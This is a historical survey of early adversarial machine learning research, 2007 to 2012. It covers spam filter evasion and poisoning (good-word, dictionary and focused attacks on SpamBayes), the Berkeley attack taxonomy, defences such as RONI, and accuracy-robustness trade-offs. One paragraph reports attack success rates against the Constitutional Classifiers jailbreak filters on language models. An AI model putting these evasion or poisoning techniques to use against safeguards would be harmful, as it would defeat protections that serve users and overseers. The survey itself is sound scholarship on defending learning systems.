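# The first workshops and seminars on machine learning in adversarial settings, 2007 to 2012

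## Spam filters, intrusion detectors and opponents who adapt: the field before 2007

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning programs whose opponents choose part of the data in order to make them fail. The first such programs to attract attention were spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch a computer or a network for break-ins. Papers on attacking them appeared from about 2004, scattered across conferences on data mining, email and security. Between 2007 and 2012 these researchers began to meet regularly, first at a workshop of NIPS, a large machine learning conference, then every year at a workshop called AISec, and in 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre for computer science in Germany. They often called their aim secure learning, meaning learning that keeps working when an opponent manipulates its data. They also listed problems they could not yet solve,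 and enough time has passed to check those lists.

### How a filter learns from examples

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes using a rule it has learned from examples. A spam filter, for instance, has two classes, spam and legitimate mail. Users label some of their messages as one or the other, and the filter learns from these which words go with which label.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out the arithmetic for the naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time. For each word the program compares how often it turns up in spam with how often it turns up in legitimate mail, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. This is the word's weight. "Viagra" gets a positive weight, a colleague's surname a negative one. The score of a new message is the sum of the weights of its words, plus a constant for how common spam is overall:

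score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because adding up the weights treats the words within each class as independent. They are not, but the method still works well. Lowd and Meek drew on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and obtained just under 290,000 features, most of them words.

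Such a filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless input judged harmful, here a legitimate message sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful input judged harmless. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, so a designer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A filter's false negative rate therefore means little without its false positive rate.

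Researchers also applied machine learning to intrusion detection. Lee and Stolfo (1998), in *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection*, proposed learning classifiers from records of how programs and users behave, instead of having experts write rules. Learning was attractive because hand-written rules often miss new intrusions, whereas a detector that has learned what normal traffic looks like can flag whatever departs from it.

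### An assumption that opponents break

The usual way of training a classifier assumes that the data it will classify come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, called this assumption stationarity. If it holds, a designer can pick the rule with the smallest total error on the training examples and expect it to do about as well on new data. Statisticians had long known that distributions drift, and had methods for tracking the changes. But Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that these methods do not cover an opponent, because they do not let the change depend on the classifier itself. The vocabulary of email shifts at Christmas whatever the filter does, whereas a spammer changes the words to which the filter gives most weight, and changes them again when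 the filter adapts.

Dalvi and colleagues therefore treated classification as a game. Spammers gain if a message gets through but lose something for each feature they change, so they look for the changes that bring its score below the filter's threshold with the smallest loss. The designer works out those changes in advance and builds a filter that accounts for them. In experiments on spam, this filter could greatly outperform one trained in the ordinary way. The method assumes that each side knows all the other's possible losses and that the spammer knows every weight in the filter, which the researchers thought unlikely in practice. They also left open whether the game has an equilibrium in general, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

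A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. They studied how much an attacker can learn about a classifier by submitting inputs, called queries, and observing its answers. They gave efficient procedures for doing this with classifiers that add up weights, such as naive Bayes.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, without altering the training data. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores above zero, and an advertisement for pills scores 4. The spammer adds the words "agenda", "minutes" and "Tuesday", each of which lowers the score by 1.5. The score falls to −0.5, so the filter lets the advertisement through.

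The spammer has to find out which words are good ones. In Lowd and Meek's tests, adding random dictionary words made things worse for the spammer, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in newspapers or other ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the right source, 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. An attacker who could send queries to the filter needed about 30 words. Such an attacker starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and turns the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds single words to this barely blocked message. Any word that gets it through must have a negative weight.

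Poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the learned classifier is wrong in a way that serves the attacker. Suppose a spammer pads thousands of advertisements with "invoice" and "delivery". Recipients report them, the filter retrains on the reports, and it learns to treat both words as signs of spam. The next real invoice then lands in the spam folder. An attacker may want this because users who lose enough real mail will switch the filter off.

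The same padded message can thus evade a filter on the day it arrives and poison it once someone reports the message, and writers of the time often failed to distinguish the two. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) found that people used "Bayesian poisoning" for both, and he separated attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that cause false positives. He also noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters said poisoning did not work, while companies selling other kinds of filter said it did. The published evidence was thin. In 2004, Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd had added common English words to spam and watched precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fall from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming's own attempt flooded a filter with one-word spam messages, each containing a different nonsense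 word, to dilute the weight of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 out of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. Two years later, an attack on the SpamBayes filter that took far less effort undermined that conclusion.

The best remedy Lowd and Meek found against good words was frequent retraining, but a filter that retrains on incoming mail can be poisoned. Graham-Cumming read their results as showing that retraining helps even when some of the new data are poisoned, though Lowd and Meek described their work on defences as preliminary.

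### The Berkeley paper of 2006

Barreno and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were the first to bring these attacks into a single classification. They classified an attack by its influence (causative if it alters the training, exploratory if it does not), by how specific its target is, and by the kind of damage it does. An integrity attack lets intrusions through as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes useless. Biggio and Roli, in their 2018 retrospective *Wild Patterns*, note that causative and exploratory attacks are now better known as poisoning and evasion, although "exploratory" in 2006 also covered probing a classifier only to learn about it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still use this division in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST,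 which gives evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks a chapter section each.

The paper contains one piece of mathematics that shows what people then hoped for. Take a detector that draws a ball of fixed radius R around the average of its training points and treats everything inside as normal. It retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker wants it to accept some point G outside the ball. The best plan is to submit points on the edge of the ball, in the direction of G. The detector accepts each one, the average shifts a little, and the ball moves with it. If there were N points to begin with and the attacker adds one per round of retraining, the first moves the centre by R/(N+1), the second by R/(N+2), and so on, each step shorter than the last. Adding up the steps shows that an attacker who wants to move the centre by D radii needs at least

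N(e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 honest points at the start, a shift of one radius costs about 1,700 hostile ones and a shift of three radii about 19,000. This is a small provable guarantee, a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of damage. It is also a fragile one. The exponential growth comes from the old data, which weigh the average down, and a detector that discarded old points to keep up with changing traffic would give it away. Barreno and colleagues offered the ball as an illustration and not as a detector anyone should use, and they called their proposed defences, such as randomising the boundary or feeding the attacker false information, speculative.

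They ended with five directions for research. They asked how much depends on secrecy, including whether exploratory attacks are trivial for an attacker who knows the whole system and which remain possible for one who knows nothing. They also asked whether game theory can suggest a way of retraining that avoids an arms race, whether the effects of attacks can be measured in order to compare algorithms and calculate risks, and whether one can prove a limit on how much information a classifier reveals about itself. The last question was when an attack can be detected from its side effects, such as drift or odd patterns in the data.

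### Where people could discuss this

The early workshops on learning and security were mostly about using learning to catch intruders. Clifton (2001), in *Workshop on Data Mining for Security Applications*, announced a half-day meeting at the security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The data mining conference ICDM followed in December 2002 with a workshop whose talks ranged from anomaly detection to "Cyberspace and the Police" (University of Minnesota, *Workshop Schedule, December 9, 2002*, 2002). For the next workshop, at ICDM (2003) in Melbourne, Florida, Philip Chan, Vipin Kumar, Wenke Lee and Srinivasan Parthasarathy listed technical difficulties that included noise in the data but not an opponent who puts it there.

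In 2004 the workshop moved to the ACM security conference and merged with one on visualisation. The call for papers, ACM CCS's *CCS Workshop on Visualization and Data Mining for Computer Security* (2004), again does not mention attacks on the learner. dblp's *1st VizSEC/DMSEC@CCS 2004* (2004) lists 19 papers, only three of them in the data mining session. One of the three, by Gaurav Tandon, Philip Chan and Debasis Mitra, dealt with removing hostile events from unlabelled data, the closest the programme came to defending a training set.

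By the end of 2006, adaptive opponents had become hard to ignore. Chan and Lippmann (2006), in *Machine Learning for Computer Security*, introduced a special topic of the Journal of Machine Learning Research for which they had accepted four of nineteen papers. In one of these, Giorgio Fumera, Ignazio Pillai and Fabio Roli used character recognition software to read the text inside spam images. At a false positive rate of 1%, this often halved the number of such messages that the filter missed. Makers of commercial filters apparently adopted the idea, and spammers responded by distorting the text until the software could no longer read it. In their closing remarks, Chan and Lippmann called for classifiers that keep performing well against an opponent who hides telling features, adds innocent ones, changes the proportion of bad inputs, or does all of this slowly enough to mislead a system that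 learns over time. They left it to further research to determine whether any systematic approach could achieve this.

Researchers working on intrusion detection, email spam and web spam each had their own venues. The RAID workshop on intrusion detection first met in Louvain-la-Neuve in 1998, according to a reading list in Purdue University's *Security Issues in Data Mining* records. Email researchers had the MIT Spam Conference and, from 2004, the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam, where Lowd and Meek presented their work on good words. The latter conference's *Call for Papers*, which Meyer (2004) passed on to the developers of SpamBayes, invited lawyers and companies as well as researchers, and Hicks (2004), in *Academics Enlist in Spam Battle*, reported 80 submissions from 11 countries. Filters could also compete in the Spam Track of TREC, a series of shared tests. Many did well there in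 2005, according to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), an article on how to defeat one of them. Web spam, the manipulation of search rankings, was the subject of AIRWeb's *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2005) in Chiba, Japan, which had eight papers and a panel that included people from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. According to AIRWeb, a little over 30 people came, and the series ran every year until 2009. These groups knew their opponents well, but none took the learning algorithm itself, whatever its use, as its subject.

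### What a meeting does for a young field

A workshop is the easiest way to find out whether enough researchers are working on a topic to make it a subject of its own. The organisers of ICDM (2003) described their workshops as an informal setting for "innovative work in progress on important new technical directions", and left the people who proposed each workshop to define its focus, review the submissions and settle the programme. Workshops suit position papers, which argue for a direction of research and need not report results. A journal special issue comes later, requires finished studies and full review, and provides a permanent record. Chan and Lippmann said they organised theirs partly because some of the work was mature.

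Dagstuhl's ordinary seminars are for recent results, but its 2012 meeting was a Perspectives Workshop. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshops*, two to four established researchers gather about 25 senior colleagues, by personal invitation, for three to five days. They review the state of a field rather than produce new results, and write a manifesto setting out its strengths, shortcomings and research priorities for policy makers as well as experts. The centre has published these manifestos as a series since 2011, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Manifestos* (2021). An open problem in a position paper may therefore be the view of two or three people, while one in a manifesto has at least held up through several days of group discussion. The manifesto's problems are also likely to be broader and less precisely defined.

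Whether a proof could answer a question matters for judging it. A proof could answer Barreno and colleagues' question about a limit on what a classifier reveals, but could hardly answer their question about how "crucial" secrecy is. Four verdicts cover what may have become of such problems by late 2026. Suppose, for example, that someone in 2008 had asked whether a spam filter can stay accurate when an attacker writes 1% of its training mail.

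- The problem is answered if it has been settled as posed, for instance by a proof that a certain filter stays accurate whatever the 1% contains.
- It is partly answered if the proof holds only for some cases, say for filters that look at no more than ten words.
- It is open if every filter anyone proposed has since fallen to a new attack, and no one has shown that all filters must.
- It is recast if mail providers no longer train on mail from strangers, and researchers now ask how to tell which contributors to trust.

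## The NIPS workshop of 2007 and the journal issue that followed it

The first meeting about attacks on learning systems in general was a one-day NIPS workshop at Whistler, north of Vancouver, on 8 December 2007. Pavel Laskov, of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST and the University of Tübingen, and Richard Lippmann, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, organised it. Lippmann had edited the 2006 journal topic on computer security with Philip Chan. The workshop was one of thirteen that NIPS lists for that day.

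Lippmann and Laskov organised the NIPS workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* when many researchers had begun to use machine learning against spam, viruses and break-ins. In all these areas, opponents manipulate training data and vary their attacks. The organisers asked whether the different applications had problems, solutions and theory in common and, more basically, whether machine learning "can indeed work well in adversarial environments". They also wanted to get security researchers and machine learning researchers to talk to each other.

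At least two of the workshop's papers are on record. In *The War Against Spam*, three Google employees, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, called the fight against spam a success story for machine learning. They wrote that their filter caught the overwhelming majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders for lost mail, which they took as a sign that it made few false positives. This evidence of few false positives is weak, since people who never open the folder will not find the mail they have lost. But they ran a very large filter against real spammers every day, and few academics could offer similar experience. The other paper is *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* by Ahmed, Feamster and Gray (2008), whose title suggests that it is about using learning against attackers, rather than about attacks on learning.

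The workshop was probably the only one of its kind at NIPS in these years. Biggio and Roli list events that show the field was well established before 2014, and this is the only NIPS workshop they name, though they do not present the list as complete. In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli cited the workshop in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* as a sign that machine learning researchers were becoming aware of the problem.

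### The call for papers of January 2008

Six weeks after the workshop, the organisers invited full-length papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Laskov (2008), in *CfP*, wrote that researchers did not yet understand well how learning systems behave against an opponent. Earlier work had found attacks on particular applications and developed algorithms that were robust in particular situations, such as when an attacker deletes features from the inputs. The field lacked theory and a view of what the applications had in common. The call grouped its questions under four headings.

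The opening question was how an opponent can influence each stage of learning. A spammer can interfere with feature extraction by hiding text in a picture, so that the filter no longer finds any words. Spammers can also interfere with training by getting misleading messages into the training data, or exploit the classification stage by adding words typical of legitimate email to an advertisement.

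Under theory, the editors asked how robust existing algorithms are "in terms of generalization ability". Generalisation is how well a learned rule does on new data, and the usual guarantees for it assume stationarity, which an attacker breaks. The editors also asked how much effort an attacker needs to evade or subvert a classifier, and what trade-offs there might be between accuracy and robustness. Lowd and Meek had measured an attacker's effort in queries, and in 2010 other researchers listed separate questions about that measure.

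The next heading, on specialised algorithms, covered how a learner can deal with particular attacks, how well such methods work in practice, and how much they reduce performance and accuracy. The last question overlaps with the one about trade-offs but is easier to answer, because a researcher can measure the effect of one algorithm's defence by running the algorithm with and without it. A general trade-off is a claim about every algorithm, including those that nobody has invented, so only a proof can establish it.

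Under the last heading, applications, the editors named computer security, spam filtering and fraud detection and asked for others. They did not mention privacy, or the possibility that an attacker might want to extract the training data instead of causing errors.

They set deadlines of 31 March 2008 for papers and 22 August for final decisions. The journal received the paper by Marco Barreno and his Berkeley colleagues on 8 April 2008 and accepted it on 15 April 2010, almost twenty months after the planned date. It appeared online that May, in an issue dated November 2010. In the meantime, Barreno and his colleagues had presented some of the paper's experiments elsewhere, and the yearly AISec workshops had begun. The issue therefore mostly recorded work that people already in the field knew about.

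### Limits on the attacker

In *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, the introduction to the issue, Laskov and Lippmann (2010) argued that the problems are tractable and interesting because real attackers can manipulate training and test data only in certain ways. A spammer's message still has to sell something, and a virus still has to run. An attacker may also control only some of the training data, or be able to change only some of the features. If an attacker could write all the training data and change any input into any other, a learner could learn little.

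Constraints of this kind make proofs possible. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, for instance, Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied detectors that, like the Berkeley ball of 2006, compare new data with a moving average. They proved that suitable outside constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. But such a proof covers only attackers who stay within the stated limits. Whether they will do so depends on people and networks, and cannot be proved mathematically.

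### The four papers

The issue contained four papers besides the editorial. In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Ofer Dekel, Ohad Shamir and Lin Xiao applied the editorial's argument. They assumed that the training data are clean but that an opponent then deletes or corrupts some features of each later input, possibly different ones each time.

In the simplest version, the attacker can delete any K features. Suppose two spam filters each add up the weights of suspicious words, subtract 5, and block a message if the result is above zero. An advertisement contains five such words. One filter gives them the weights 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gives each of them 2.4, so both score the advertisement at 7. If the spammer removes the most suspicious word, the first filter's score drops to −1 and the message gets through. The second filter's score drops only to 4.6,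 and the spammer has to remove three words to get it below zero. A learner that expects deletions should therefore spread its weight across many features.

Such weights are hard to find efficiently. There are about 17 trillion ways to delete 10 features out of 100, so a program cannot check them all for every training example. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao wrote the problem as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, without listing each possible deletion. They also adapted the perceptron, an algorithm that goes through the examples in turn and corrects its weights after mistakes. For both methods they proved bounds on the classifier's error on new data under attack. The designer still has to guess how much the attacker can delete. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, but a guess that is too high makes the filter ignore useful evidence.

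Yingbo Song, Michael Locasto, Angelos Stavrou, Angelos Keromytis and Salvatore Stolfo reported a discouraging result in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*. Shellcode is a short piece of code that an attacker injects into a computer and runs there. A polymorphic engine rewrites this code for every attack. It encrypts most of the code with a new key, leaving only a small decoding routine readable, and then varies that routine too. Attackers can also pad the result until its bytes have the same statistics as normal traffic.

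The five researchers measured how much variety such engines produce and how well the output evades detectors. They concluded that modelling this kind of code with signatures (fixed patterns of bytes) or with certain statistical models is probably intractable. A string of ten bytes can take about 10²⁴ values. Most of these do nothing useful, but even a tiny fraction of them would overwhelm any list of signatures. The experiments support this conclusion but do not prove that such modelling is impossible. The conclusion applies to detectors that describe the attack. A detector that describes normal traffic does not need such a list, although the padding is designed to evade such detectors.

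*Graph regularization methods for Web spam detection*, by Jacob Abernethy, Olivier Chapelle and Carlos Castillo, describes WITCH, a program that learns simultaneously from the content of websites and the links between them. It gives each site a spam score based on its features and adds a penalty during training whenever a site with a low score links to one with a high score. The reasoning is that honest sites seldom link to spam, though spam sites often link to honest ones. Spammers control their own pages but cannot easily get reputable sites to link to them. WITCH matched or beat the best methods of the time on a standard collection of web pages. The collection was fixed, so the test could not show how spammers would have responded to the program.

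The fourth paper, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), was the most influential. It developed the classification of attacks from the Berkeley group's 2006 paper. The group now treated the three dimensions as independent, which gives eight classes of attack, and sorted the published attacks into them. Almost none of those attacks caused false positives without influencing the training data. The group suspected that attackers who want to shut a system down but cannot influence its training have easier ways to do it.

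They also modeled learning under attack as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing hostile data. In an evasion attack, the algorithm learns a classifier from training data the attacker has not influenced, and the attacker's procedure generates test inputs using whatever information the attacker can obtain about that classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker also influences the training data. Because the defender moves first, the attacker can respond to the choice of algorithm. In the earlier game of Dalvi and colleagues, the defender moved last, and the spammer could not react to the resulting filter.

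The paper's main experiments were poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter that learns from the words in its owner's mail. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary. The recipient marks them as spam, and the filter learns that nearly every word is a sign of spam. The Berkeley group tried this on training sets of 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. A list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, did much more damage than an ordinary dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Even the ordinary dictionary led to a false positive rate of 10%, which the group considered enough to make a filter unusable.

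Their focused attack aims at a single message, such as a competitor's offer to a customer. The attacker guesses some of the words in the offer and sends spam full of them. In tests on 200 target messages, an attacker with a one-half chance of guessing each word did about as much harm to the target as the Usenet list did to mail in general. Partial guesses were enough because the filter came to treat the words in the attack as far more suspicious and the remaining words as only slightly less so. The Berkeley attacks, which block legitimate mail, need relatively few messages. Graham-Cumming had needed hundreds of thousands to poison a filter, but he was trying to get spam delivered.

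Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before learning from it. The system trains one classifier without the message and another with it, then compares the two on messages whose classes are already known. If the new message causes substantially more errors, the system discards it. They reported that RONI mitigates some of the attacks. A dictionary message causes so much mail to be misclassified that the test should catch it. A focused attack is harder to catch, because the message it is meant to block has not yet arrived and the test set may contain nothing like it. RONI also takes a lot of computation, since it trains classifiers many times for every new message.

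They also discussed combining several classifiers and giving more weight to those that have done well so far. For some versions of this scheme, theorists had proved that the combination does almost as well in the long run as its best single member. This result is strong because it holds whatever data the attacker sends, but it only compares the combination with its members. If an attack fools all of them, it fools the combination too, and the guarantee still holds.

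### What the issue left unanswered

The issue dealt best with the call's question about threats. The Berkeley classification covered attacks on training and on the finished classifier in enough detail for other researchers to build on. The papers showed weaknesses in a spam filter and in signatures for shellcode, but offered no general theory of how robust existing algorithms were. They discussed the attacker's effort only in particular cases, for example as the share of training mail that an attacker has to write. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao gave the best answer on specialised algorithms, with proofs for a clearly defined attack. The issue contained no new applications, as people had been working on email spam, web spam and intrusions for years.

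Laskov and Lippmann ended their summary of the issue with a list of problems for future research: predicting how arms races between attackers and learners will develop, finding defences that last, and developing algorithms that can handle the amounts of data found on the internet. The list did not include the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although it was not the main subject of any of the four papers.

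### Must a robust classifier give up accuracy?

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever an attacker does to them within a stated limit, such as deleting five words or slightly changing every pixel of a picture. An attacker may do nothing, so robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. People disagree about whether increasing robust accuracy must reduce ordinary accuracy.

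Barreno and colleagues wrote that making an algorithm more robust against the worst case will generally make it less effective on average. They offered no proof, but they had an example in the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, which treats an innocent-looking message as possible spam in disguise. If spammers stop disguising their messages, it misjudges some mail that an ordinary filter would get right.

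Randomness has a similar drawback, although it can help the defender. Biggio and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a spammer who gains 5 if a message gets through a filter. The filter uses either a lenient or a strict boundary, each with a probability of one half. The spammer loses 3 by changing the message enough to pass the lenient boundary and 6 by changing it enough to pass the strict one. A spammer who knows that the filter is using the lenient boundary makes the smaller change and gains 5 − 3 = 2 overall. One who does not know which boundary is in use can expect 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the smaller change and 5 − 6 = −1 from the larger, and so does best to leave the message unchanged, which means that the filter blocks it. But the more the possible boundaries differ, the more likely it is that some are bad, and too much randomness can cancel the benefit. For their tests, Biggio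 and colleagues drew up 100 sets of weights for the filter SpamAssassin and fitted each to only 1,000 messages, as a compromise between keeping the spammer uncertain and keeping the filter accurate.

The evidence remained of this kind for some years. *SoK* (2016), a survey of attacks and defences, described the tensions between a model's complexity, accuracy and resilience as "possibly unavoidable". Biggio and Roli recommended plotting a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may be less accurate than another as soon as an attack begins.

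*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, gave a proof based on an artificial example. Each input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time, and 400 weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.15 for one class and −0.15 for the other, so on its own it is right only 56% of the time. The average of all 400 has a standard deviation of just 0.05, which puts its centre three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

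If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.3, they can move the centre of the weak features from +0.15 to −0.15, or the other way round, and the accuracy of the average falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature stays on the same side of zero, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No cleverer rule can have both advantages. Consider an input whose strong feature points to one class while its weak features point to the other. If there has been no attack, the weak features are almost certainly right. If there has been one, the strong feature is probably right, and the two kinds of input look the same. Every classifier has to follow one or the other. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

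δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time when not under attack can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data or computing power would not change this, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

Real data may not resemble this example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues, considers data in which any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest unaltered one. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier makes no errors, with or without an attack. The researchers also measured the distances in several collections of pictures. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, any two pictures from different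 classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in the usual tests may change each pixel by up to 0.031, so the pictures are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

But that classifier would have to know every possible picture and its class, while a real one has to learn from a limited number of examples. Ludwig Schmidt, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in one simple model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

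In experiments, making classifiers robust has lowered their ordinary accuracy, though the loss has shrunk. The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains a program on examples altered to cause errors. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), ordinary accuracy fell from 95% to 87%, and robust accuracy was only about 46%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues used larger networks and many artificial pictures to reach a robust accuracy of 74% and an ordinary accuracy of about 94%. Ordinary classifiers were by then close to 100%. They also found that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% however far the method was scaled up, and that people would do no better, because some of the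 altered pictures no longer show what their labels say. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from how the test defines an attack.

Companies that place filters around language models to stop people from obtaining dangerous information face the same choice as the designers of spam filters did in 2007. An early version of the filter that Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a still lower refusal rate of 0.05%. So a filter can become much harder to beat while refusing very few additional harmless requests. These figures cover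 only the attacks that people or programs tried, though, and robust accuracy in the strict sense would have to cover all the others.

The question is partly answered. A robust classifier provably has to give up accuracy on some kinds of data and provably does not on others, so there is no general law of the sort that Barreno and colleagues expected. Most real problems seem to allow a classifier that is both robust and accurate, but nobody knows how to learn one from a realistic amount of data, and the robust image classifiers that people can train still lose several points of accuracy. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues still lists the full description of such trade-offs as an open research problem.

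## The AISec workshops, 2008 to 2012

On 27 October 2008, while the special issue's papers were still under review, Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon held the first ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence, or AISec, in Alexandria, Virginia. It ran alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, which had also hosted the data mining workshops of 2001 and 2004. Balfanz and Staddon chaired AISec again in Chicago the next year. In their welcome to that second meeting, published with the proceedings (ACM 2009), they gave its mission as "to stimulate increased collaboration between the Security and AI communities". They thought such collaboration was the best way to gain the security and privacy benefits of information that was now everywhere.

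This aim was wider than that of the NIPS workshop, where Laskov and Lippmann had asked whether learning can work at all against an opponent. Balfanz and Staddon welcomed any work that combined the two fields, even if nobody was attacking the learner.

### The first programme

AISec received 20 submissions in 2008 and accepted seven research papers and two position papers. dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008) lists all nine by session. Four of them used learning as a tool for security. Among these, Josep Lluis Berral and colleagues proposed a defence against flooding attacks, which overload a network with traffic. Urko Zurutuza, Roberto Uribeetxeberria and Diego Zamboni generated worm signatures automatically, and Marius Kloft and colleagues, including Laskov, automated the choice of features for an anomaly detector.

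In the fourth paper, Yan Zhou and Meador Inge detected malicious programs by compressing them. A compression program saves space by predicting each byte from the bytes before it, so it works best on files similar to those it has already processed. Zhou and Inge trained one compression model on malicious programs and another on harmless ones, and assigned each new program to the class whose model predicted it better.

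Only one paper, *Open problems in the security of learning*, was about attacks on learning itself. It was a position paper by Marco Barreno and seven colleagues at Berkeley.

The other four papers dealt with neither. Waseem Daher and Ran Canetti generalised the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. People could solve CAPTCHAs, but programs at the time mostly could not. Patrick Kelley and colleagues studied programs that learn a user's privacy settings but leave the user in control. Rachel Greenstadt and Jacob Beal wrote the second position paper, on security for personal devices.

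The last of the four, on reputation, was closely related to secure learning. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Ian Pye studied systems that score the contributors to a shared text, such as an encyclopedia, by how long their edits survive. A cheat can open many accounts and have them approve one another's edits. The three researchers designed a scoring rule under which a group of accounts cannot raise its highest reputation without doing useful work. As in poisoning, the cheat supplies some of the data from which the program computes its scores, but the program is not a classifier and does not learn from labelled examples. Including this paper would raise the count of papers on manipulated data from one to two out of nine.

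### What the keynote speakers wanted

Christopher Clifton of Purdue University, who had announced the 2001 workshop, spoke on "Opportunities for private and secure machine learning". He had set out his worries about the subject a year earlier, in *Is Privacy Still an Issue for Data Mining?* (2007). In 2000, researchers had published the first methods for learning from data without exposing individual records. Clifton, Jiang and colleagues recalled in the written version of the talk that only half a dozen papers on such methods had appeared by about 2002. Five years later there were many methods and some working programs, but Clifton saw little sign that anybody used them.

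One early method, perturbation, adds random noise to each record. Suppose 10,000 people each shift their age by a random amount of up to 30 years in either direction before handing it over. A single altered age reveals little, but the shifts nearly cancel out in the average, which is typically off by only about 0.2 years. Clifton noted that a prize-winning 2003 paper had found problems with this method when records contain several attributes. Attributes such as age, income and years of employment tend to go together, and someone who knows this can filter out some of the noise. Another early method, secure multiparty computation, lets several organisations compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

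Clifton contrasted this slow uptake with that of data mining itself, where a fast algorithm published in 1994 was in a commercial product perhaps a year later. He wondered whether private data mining had "missed the boat", and asked researchers to start by defining privacy. Without a definition, nobody can prove that a method protects it. His request also brought AISec a subject that Laskov and Lippmann had left out of their call for papers.

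The other keynote speaker, Carl Landwehr of the University of Maryland, looked much further ahead. His magazine column *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (Landwehr, 2008), which has almost the same title as his talk, discusses Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would be more intelligent than people by 2040 or 2050. Landwehr asked whether such machines would defend themselves better than the computers of 2008, and whether people would also use the machines' intelligence for attacks. Neither question is about fooling a program that learns, so only Clifton's keynote touched on the security of learning, and it dealt mainly with privacy.

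### Four more programmes

AISec met every autumn from then on, alongside the same conference. Over the five years it accepted 49 of 101 submissions. The table sorts these 49 papers by main subject and leaves out keynotes, invited papers and posters. The figures for 2011 come from Rubinstein (2011), in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, and the others come from ACM.

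| Workshop | Submitted | Accepted | Attacks on learning | Learning used for security | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
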